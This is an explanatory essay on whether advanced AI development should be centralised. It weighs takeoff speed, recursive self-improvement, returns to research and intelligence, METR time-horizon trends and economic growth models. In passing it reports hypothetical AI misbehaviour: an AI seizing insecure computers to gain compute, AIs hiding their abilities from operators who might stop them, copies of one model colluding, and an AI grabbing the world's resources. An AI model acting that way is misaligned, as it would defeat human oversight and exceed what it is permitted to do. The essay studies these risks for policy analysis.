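# Should AI be centralised? How takeoff speed, self-improvement and diminishing returns bear on the answer

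## What would it mean to centralise AI, and why might its growth decide the matter?

Centralising AI means putting one body in control of developing the most advanced AI, or of access to it. The usual historical model is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs, although Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Competing firms developed most other technologies, including electric motors, cars and office software, and governments regulated the results. AI has so far developed the same way, with a handful of American and Chinese companies competing to build the strongest systems. Whether that should continue depends partly on values, such as how much one fears a tyrant or an accident. Many writers hold that it also depends on how AI grows.

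A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong argues that if takeoff is slow, AI does not improve itself, and extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains, then AI looks "a lot like any other technology". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Under these conditions, the commenter writes, forcing AI under central control "just enables tyranny" and gives up much of the benefit, perhaps permanently, to a ruler who promised protection from bad AIs.

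The comment belongs to a thread under *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The thread's opening comment, signed Roko Mijic, described a world with hundreds of AI designs at work in rival firms. A firm whose AI tried to seize the world's resources would meet resistance from all the others, and from governments with their own AI. One reader replied that the firms' AIs may be instances of a few models with shared goals, and so may collude. Even without collusion, Mijic's scenario depends on rivals of roughly equal strength, and the three conditions in the later comment would keep them that way.

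Even if centralising AI is a mistake when growth is slow, it does not follow that centralising is right when growth is fast. A single project that controlled fast-growing AI would be better placed to impose tyranny than one that controlled an ordinary technology. Slow growth weakens the case for taking that risk, because there is no need to stop one developer from pulling far ahead and there is time to correct mistakes. There are also options other than one project or many. MIRI, for example, expects fast growth and concludes that governments should halt development altogether.

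### What one body might control

Proposals to centralise AI can differ greatly. A developer gathers computing power (specialised chips in data centres) and uses it to train a model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and whoever holds the weights can run the model or sell access to it. One body could control any of these steps, or could only have the power to forbid others from taking them.

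| What one body controls | How it would work | What others could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One project alone trains the most capable models | Adapt the finished models and sell services |
| Computing power | One body owns or allots the large stocks of AI chips | Compete with the share they receive |
| Model weights | One body guards the weights and lets nobody copy them | Train their own models, if they have the chips |
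| Access | One body decides who may use a model, and for what | Build rival models |
| Permission | One authority approves or refuses each large training run | Do all the building, under licence |

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes a narrow form of central training for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the opening stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would refine them and compete for customers. The note also describes central permission without central training, where many projects continue but each needs one body's approval before it trains a significantly more capable AI. Elsewhere, Forethought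 suggests that international projects restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting, though the author is unsure that this is technically feasible. Open-weight models are at the opposite extreme, because anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can control access to them afterwards.

The body in charge might be a company that has pulled ahead of its rivals, a state, or a coalition of states. The choice matters a good deal if the first AGI project might grow into a world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that this possibility is a reason for governments rather than a company to lead the project, for a coalition of democracies to run it, and for its arrangements to expire after a fixed time.

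Public ownership is another separate matter. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to the government owning part of the AI companies. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), one bill would make certain firms give half their equity to a state-managed fund. Such a fund could own half of several rivals while they continued to race one another.

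Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management. That record is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls if AI resembles the earlier technologies, but whether it does is in dispute.

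### Will AI concentrate by itself?

People often go from predicting that AI will end up in one place to proposing that it should. They reason that if a single project is coming anyway, it is better to design a good one early. Forethought accepts that inference but doubts the prediction that a single project is coming.

One argument for the forecast is that as training runs grow more expensive, fewer organisations can pay for them. But there may still be room for more than one developer. If training a leading model costs $100 billion and the market for its services brings in $250 billion, two developers who split the market take $125 billion each and cover their costs, so a second has reason to enter. Another argument is that a developer whose AI has taken over AI research might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and dominate the world. Forethought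 takes this danger seriously but thinks that outside oversight, or a duty to sell somewhat weaker models to competitors, could make it very unlikely. It also expects governments to be heavily involved for reasons of national security, possibly through contracts and partnerships with several firms.

The distinction matters to opponents of centralisation too. If the market tends towards one developer, they will need antitrust action or compulsory sharing to keep AI dispersed. The strength of that tendency depends largely on how AI grows.

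### Three facts about growth

A slow takeoff lasts years or decades and passes through stages that outsiders can see, while a fast one lasts months or less. Mobile phones developed slowly, from the brick-sized phones of the 1980s to the pocket computers of the 2010s, through a long series of models that rivals could buy, take apart and copy. If one maker had made all that progress in a month, competitors and regulators could not have responded until it was over. A fast takeoff can be local, meaning that one developer or system gains most of the new capability while the rest of the world stays behind. It can also be general, as in the economist Robin Hanson's model of a world economy that doubles within months. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) contrasts that model with the runaway growth of a single machine.

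Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. In the weak version people still do much of the work, as when a programmer has an AI write some of the software for training its successor, while in the strong version AI does all of it. Such a loop can exist without speeding anything up. Machinists have used lathes to cut parts for more accurate lathes for centuries without causing runaway progress, since each improvement also took ideas, metal and labour from outside. AI would differ from ordinary technology if it showed self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. The LessWrong commenter's "no recursive self-improvement" makes most sense as a denial of that acceleration, since taken literally it would rule out even the programmer's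 use of AI.

"Diminishing returns" causes more confusion, because it has two senses. The first concerns returns to research effort, meaning how much AI improves for each addition of work. These returns can diminish in the way that a student's first ten hours of revision may add twenty points to a mark and the next ten only five. Researchers measure them with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. The second sense concerns returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an AI can achieve in the world for a given rise in its capability. For example, a careful ten-year-old can draw every game of noughts and crosses against a world chess champion, because extra intelligence doesn't help against a player who makes no mistakes.

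Returns to research effort affect whether AI capability keeps accelerating, while returns to intelligence affect whether a lead in capability brings power. One can be high while the other is low. AI might become more intelligent with little effort in a world where extra intelligence is of little use, or each improvement might take ten times as much effort as the last and still give its owner a decisive new weapon. To dominate through superior AI, a developer would need a lead in capability, and that lead would have to bring power.

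Yudkowsky's sketch of an "intelligence fizzle", one of several scenarios in the paper, shows how easily returns to research effort can be confused with returns to intelligence. Suppose performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back log(*w*), and if it reinvests the gain it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. Starting from 1,000 units, with natural logarithms, the returns are about 6.908, then 6.915, and then barely change. This is an argument about returns to research effort. But in the accompanying story, engineers can build machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and the machines achieve little because the easy scientific discoveries have already been made. That is a claim about returns to intelligence, and it could be false even if returns to research effort were logarithmic.

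### From Good's machine to the quarrel over openness

The strong version of the loop is an old idea. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces it to a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good named it in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The term now means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this proviso, which appears in the fuller text in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good also wrote that human survival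 depends on building the machine early, a line included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

Good's reasoning shows that better machines would follow, but not how much better. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". The premise is that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each gain were only half the size of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first.

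The question of who should control powerful AI became a public dispute in December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI and promised to make its work available to everyone. Altman argued that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as a mostly decent population does, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly stronger than everything else. Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander replied with a parable in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). In it, philanthropists who fear a monopoly on uranium discover how to make an atomic bomb from the parts of a Model T engine. They mail the instructions to every household, even though the bomb's most common fault is to explode on the workbench and destroy the hemisphere.

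Alexander's objection to openness depended on how fast AI improved. If AI rose gradually past human level, many comparable systems would exist, people could adjust them as they went, and openness would help to stop any one owner from gaining too much power. He saw the danger in a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves abruptly and fast. In his example, an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January has by 1 February proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. Then a careful team might discover the principles of AI, publish them, and hold off for years of testing, while a careless team downloaded the work and ran it without testing.

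Alexander used evolution to argue that a hard takeoff is plausible. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to spear-carrying hominids, but only tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. On an imaginary scale of evolutionary work, Alexander put chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. This scale links effort directly to power over the world, so it merges the two kinds of return, as the fizzle story does in the opposite direction. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports secrecy rather than centralisation, because several secretive companies can still compete.

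The essay reached the people it criticised. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent it to Musk with a warning that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous, according to court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, largely conceded the point. He wrote, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to its goal. Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later in response to a lawsuit from Musk.

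In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. Openness about safety and goals seemed beneficial to him, but open code and science might tighten the race so much that the winner would have to forgo safety measures. Hibbard replied directly to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He linked the speed of takeoff to the amount of computing resources that human-level AI would need, and wanted public opinion to turn against large secret projects.

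A decade later, Alexander came round to the importance of computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Alexander explains that the critics of OpenAI's original plan "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They pictured AI as algorithms that could simply leak, allowing anyone who obtained one to become a leading laboratory. In practice, people who download an open-weight model can use it but cannot advance the frontier with it, and Alexander is now neutral on whether such models should exist. Alexander's description of the critics is a little too broad, since both Sutskever and Hibbard had mentioned hardware, but it fits OpenAI's own account that it realised only in early 2017 that AGI would take vast computing power.

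The revision also changes what centralising AI would involve. If algorithms could leak and run anywhere, centralising AI would require keeping them secret. But the strongest models need enormous data centres, so only a few organisations can build such models. Some concentration therefore happens without any policy, and a government that wanted more would know where the data centres are.

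## What separates a slow takeoff from a fast one?

Alexander's example of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from cow level to far beyond human level in a month, combines three features that need not go together. The takeoff is short, it skips the intermediate stages, and it happens inside one project. People who argue about "slow" and "fast" takeoff often have only one of these in mind. A shorter takeoff gives governments and rivals less time to react. If AI skips the intermediate stages, weaker systems may give little warning of what is coming. The third feature bears most directly on centralisation, because growth inside one project could let a single developer dominate.

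A smooth takeoff can still be short. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it.

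A takeoff can also be quick without being local, as in Hanson's model of a world economy that doubles within months. Hanson, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, puts the present doubling time at about fifteen years and expects the transition to last about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries. Thousands of firms could share in that growth, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. A jump also need not bring a quick takeoff. Heavier-than-air flight went from impossible to possible within a few years, but mass air travel took decades more.

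The usual terms hide these differences. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that "slow" has come to mean "smooth", even though a smooth takeoff may finish at an earlier date because useful early systems help build later ones. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* also distinguish how quickly AI improves from how quickly its effect on the world increases. For example, AI might become superhuman in a laboratory while hospitals and building sites carry on as before.

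### Yudkowsky's closed loop

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson and uses an analogy with compound interest. A £100 bond that pays 10% a year yields £500 over fifty years if the investor spends the interest, but an investor who puts every payment into more bonds ends up with about £11,700. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that an AI rewriting its own way of thinking would be like the investor who reinvests. People had improved computers enormously, but the brains that designed the computers had stayed the same. He thought it would be very odd if computers kept improving along the same curve once the improved computers were doing the research.

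Yudkowsky expected one of two outcomes. Each improvement might make too little further improvement possible, and progress would "peter out". Or each might bring more than enough for the next, and the AI would go "FOOM", the debate's word for runaway growth. Growth would continue for years at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at just the right rate. He called this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole". Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists similarly call steady exponential growth a "knife-edge" solution, because slightly weaker or stronger feedback makes growth slower or faster than exponential.

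Yudkowsky also described ways a slow loop might suddenly speed up. Suppose an AI would need fifty years to make all its planned changes to itself, but then gets ten thousand times as much computing power by taking over poorly secured computers across the internet or renting a bigger cloud. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also runs on the extra hardware. He compared this to piling up uranium until a chain reaction sustains itself. He expected another jump when AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject.

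Readers raised objections under the essay that still matter. One noted that a compounding loop can grow at any rate, and that a savings account at 2%, for example, is a closed loop that neither fizzles nor explodes. Another asked why Yudkowsky, who thought the course of a takeoff too complicated to calculate, did not admit that he didn't know what would happen. Yudkowsky answered that the speeds that seem normal to people are a tiny part of the possible range, as temperatures at which people can live are rare in the universe. A reader then objected that at least the first stretch would run at a human pace, because people would do all the improving in the early years and AI would depend on the human economy for its parts even after that.

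Yudkowsky's point about speeds has some force for a loop with no people in it, but much less for one in which AI does a tenth of the research, then a third, then a half, because AI takes over that loop gradually. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that his argument gives a good reason to expect very rapid progress once AI surpasses people at everything relevant, but doesn't show how the pace will rise before then. A jump would require AI's ability to improve AI to go from nothing to something in a single step.

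### Christiano's slightly worse AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, based the main reply on that gradual closing of the loop in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which Alexander discusses in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The essay starts from the common observation that engineers who can build something impressive this year could probably have built a slightly less impressive version last year. So AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Christiano adds that the slightly worse version would still be valuable enough to transform the world. On this view, AI still has large effects in a slow takeoff, and they begin well before anyone has superintelligence.

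By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if output goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a year without such a period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. At roughly the recent rate of 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. If Christiano is right that the takeoff will be slow, world output will grow some six times as fast as today for several years before the explosive stage begins.

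The result of the test depends heavily on how quickly AI's contribution grows. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, supposes that AI output adds to human output. If people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples every year, the total doubles from 200 to 400 in the year when AI output goes from 100 to 300. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1 unit to 100, so the total almost doubled, from 101 to 200. A little growth in human output completes that earlier doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

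If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the total first doubles within a year when AI goes from 12.5 to 125 units, taking the total from 112.5 to 225. Total output had risen by only an eighth over the preceding four years, so this takeoff is fast, even though AI output grew smoothly. Christiano's test therefore measures the pace of AI's economic impact, and a takeoff can count as fast without any jump in AI output. The commenter had raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

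Earlier technologies mostly support Christiano's starting point. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several respects and improved over centuries through many small inventions. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* discusses two exceptions. Few people were working on powered flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. A nuclear chain reaction does not occur at all until every necessary piece is in place. Because many people work on AI, a jump in AI would probably require a similar threshold in intelligence itself.

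Yudkowsky thinks that such a threshold exists. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of their effect on the planet. Christiano's essay had already answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities remained available. AI companies look for such improvements. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to have a sales department, and whose sales shoot up as soon as it opens one. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a small change in design can bring mastery of a huge range of new tasks. Christiano's answer weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't rule out a threshold, because companies can only use the improvements they find.

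Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would reveal the change in time. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road and hold up a vaccine that took a day to design. An AI that expected its operators to stop it might hide its abilities. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. This makes his view hard to check, because normal growth before the disaster would not count against it.

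### Hanson's many pieces in many firms

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree more about where growth will happen than about how fast it can be. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson describes intelligence as a large collection of tools, most useful for only some tasks. A mind like this grows through many small additions, as an industrial economy does, and no single firm is likely to invent most of them.

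Hanson's evidence comes from other innovations. The best locomotives have become faster and more efficient since about 1800, with the largest jumps making up a small part of the total improvement. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a larger step than usual, but thought it was consistent with the previous seventy years of computing. His *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) argues that a local takeoff would require three things that are each rare and even rarer together: an advance would have to be very large, improve abilities broadly, and stay secret within one project for a long time.

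Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) discusses a related idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, who pictured advanced AI as many narrow services, often from separate firms. One service might translate, another might test software, and others would learn new tasks, so improvement would not happen inside any single system. Hanson quotes critics who replied that a unified system usually outperforms one assembled from parts.

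The evidence so far favours the critics in that argument. The leading systems of 2026 are general models that use the same weights to write software, do mathematics and answer legal questions. Hanson's 2019 estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away also looks far too long. But several firms can each own a general model. Hanson observed in *Foom Update* (2022) that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and rival companies still compete at the frontier. Even in a gradual takeoff, though, one of them might keep or widen a lead.

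Hanson said in 2019 that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, is a plausible candidate. But even a large advance in technique stays with one laboratory only if others cannot copy it, and every major laboratory took up the transformer after Google researchers published it in 2017.

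### What would count for each view

Some observations would separate the three views, while others fit more than one of them.

| Observation | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until the end |
| Output doubles within a year, straight after ordinary growth | A fast takeoff by Christiano's test | Christiano's forecast |
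| One new idea lifts a model far above the earlier trend | Yudkowsky's threshold | Christiano and Hanson, who expect many small steps |
| AI speeds up AI research moderately before it can do all of it | Christiano's "mediocre" stage | A loop that closes in one step |
| Rival firms keep producing comparable models | Hanson | A takeoff that is already local |
| Test scores soar while output stays on trend | Yudkowsky, weakly | Christiano, if it lasts until AI can do most work |

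### The record to late 2026

The most widely cited measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

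METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Growth then sped up, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tests in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated growth of about tenfold a year but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

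Progress was faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about twelve. By March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

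By then METR was running short of difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 took a person eight hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress continued exponentially on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

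Statisticians have found weaknesses in the measure, but these weaknesses affect single scores more than the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks taking a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Above half an hour, the relation between task length and difficulty is more regular, so recent doublings are easier to compare with one another.

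*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could still shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's more skilled testers took the harder tasks, but the data needed to check this were not public.

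On the question of jumps, this record favours Christiano and Hanson. Greenblatt noted that 2025 brought several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's but no very large leap in ability. The stage of mediocre self-improvement also seems to have arrived. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Yudkowsky's choice between a fizzle and an explosion left little room for a loop that doubles the pace of progress while people still do much of the work. Progress could still speed up sharply once people are no longer needed, so the record is weaker evidence about how long the rest of the takeoff will last.

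### Why this is not yet a fast takeoff

By Christiano's test, neither kind of takeoff has happened. Growth of 3% a year raises world output by about an eighth in four years, but even a slow takeoff requires it to double in that time. A time horizon that grows tenfold in a year does not contradict this, because it measures the difficulty of tasks, not the value of economic output.

METR itself gives reasons why an AI with a long time horizon can't necessarily do a whole job. It bases its timings on how long tasks take a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, whereas employees rely on years of familiarity with their own code and colleagues. Most of its tasks involve software, and AI's abilities vary widely between fields. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, but most jobs involve dealing with other people and meeting standards that no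 program can score. AI does worse when people judge its work as a whole.

AI revenue is closer to Christiano's measure, but it too can grow quickly with little effect on world output. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so an industry that sold $1 trillion of AI services a year would account for less than 1% of it. In the example of tenfold growth, AI goes from about a tenth of a unit to 1.25 units in a year, and total output rises by barely 1%. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to output, since a firm may pay for AI with money it used to spend on other software, or gain far more from AI than it pays. Share prices are an even less direct guide, because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn, as with Anthropic's very successful stock-market listing in November 2026.

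So fast growth from a small base could lead to either a slow or a fast takeoff. If AI's contribution to output roughly triples each year, the economy should pass through Christiano's intermediate stage. If it grows much faster, the economy may skip that stage, with little warning in ordinary growth figures. The test also works only in hindsight, since nobody could confirm a slow takeoff until output had doubled over four years, or a fast one until output had doubled within a single year.

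## When does AI that improves AI speed up, and when does it fizzle out?

If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI was already speeding up AI research in 2026. That alone doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because a better research tool can raise the pace just once. For the pace to keep rising without more staff or chips, each improvement has to add enough research capacity to outweigh the next one being harder to find. Economists modelled this mathematically for technology in general in the 1990s, and most recent models of recursive self-improvement build on that work.

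### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how fast technology advances:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Training a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, so by this measure A rose about 700-fold.

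The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of progress. But as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, some of them will do the same work, and two copies of a paper are worth no more than one. When λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

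The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI developers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). They can make each discovery only once, so later gains take more work.

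Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. When β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of A cuts the rate by about 30%. Jones argued that technology kept growing for so long because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. AI might escape this pattern if its own progress could supply the extra researchers much faster than population growth does.

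### Letting AI do the research

Suppose that AI can do all the research itself, with no people involved. The supply of labour then depends on how many copies of the AI a developer can run:

L = CA

C is the computing power available for research. A is efficiency, as before, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with CA in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

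If computing power is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which we can call k. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = k A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

The percentage growth rate is now kA^(p−1). It rises with A if the growth exponent p is above 1, stays constant if p is exactly 1, and falls if p is below 1. Since p is 1 + λ − β, it exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which means the AI researchers added by each improvement speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it.

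An equivalent test uses the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If people do the research, and both their effort and efficiency grow at steady rates, then efficiency's growth rate, δL^λ/A^β, is constant, so A^β must grow as fast as L^λ. A therefore doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort, which makes r equal to λ/β. (Cumulative effort grows at the same steady rate as current effort, so r is the same for both.) If r is 1.2, doubling effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Once AI does the research, that means 1.2 doublings of the number of researchers, which is more than the one doubling needed to repeat the gain.

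Both r and p exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so the two tests always agree. But their values can be very different. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, r is 3 and p is 1.2. They are easy to confuse because Ord writes "r" for the exponent p, while Forethought and most of the economists use r for the ratio.

The table compares two cases with the same β. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

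| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Total time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

When λ is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Because the times keep shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years, when the equation makes efficiency infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects it to happen literally, since some limit would make the equation stop fitting first.

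When λ is 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Economists call this fizzling out, although efficiency never stops rising. It grows roughly as the tenth power of time, which is slower than exponential growth but still fast for a long while.

### A fizzle can begin with a burst

Even when r is below 1, progress might suddenly speed up when AI takes over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If they could run a thousand times as many and λ is 0.4, progress would be 1,000^0.4, or about 16, times faster.

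If people had been doubling efficiency once a year, the next ten doublings would then take about ten and a half months instead of ten years. Progress would slow from this new peak very gradually. With β at 0.5, efficiency would have to rise a trillionfold before progress slowed to the human pace. Even with r at only 0.8, this would be an intelligence explosion by the usual definition, because it would compress years of progress into months. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration but not a sudden and very large speed-up.

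The calculation depends on λ staying the same while the number of researchers rises a thousandfold, which Trammell finds implausible. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and some of those steps have to wait for others. Similarly, more chips let an AI developer run more experiments at once, but each experiment includes calculations that must happen in order.

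Trammell's model therefore includes "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets many researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software that divides a project among AI agents and combines their results. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may bring a higher growth rate that does not keep rising.

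AI researchers have some advantages over human ones here. New copies need no training and can share code and experimental records instantly. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has properly measured how much these effects matter, so the sixteenfold jump is better read as an upper estimate for λ = 0.4 than as a forecast.

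### Improvement comes in rounds

Jones's equation also treats progress as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped with research. In August 2026 Ord pointed out that AI improves in rounds. A developer uses one model to help design the next, and benefits from the new model's abilities only after training it. Feedback between a microphone and a speaker also grows in steps, because each increase in sound has to reach the microphone before it can be amplified again. If they are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second, which is too short to matter much. In AI development, a step can last for months.

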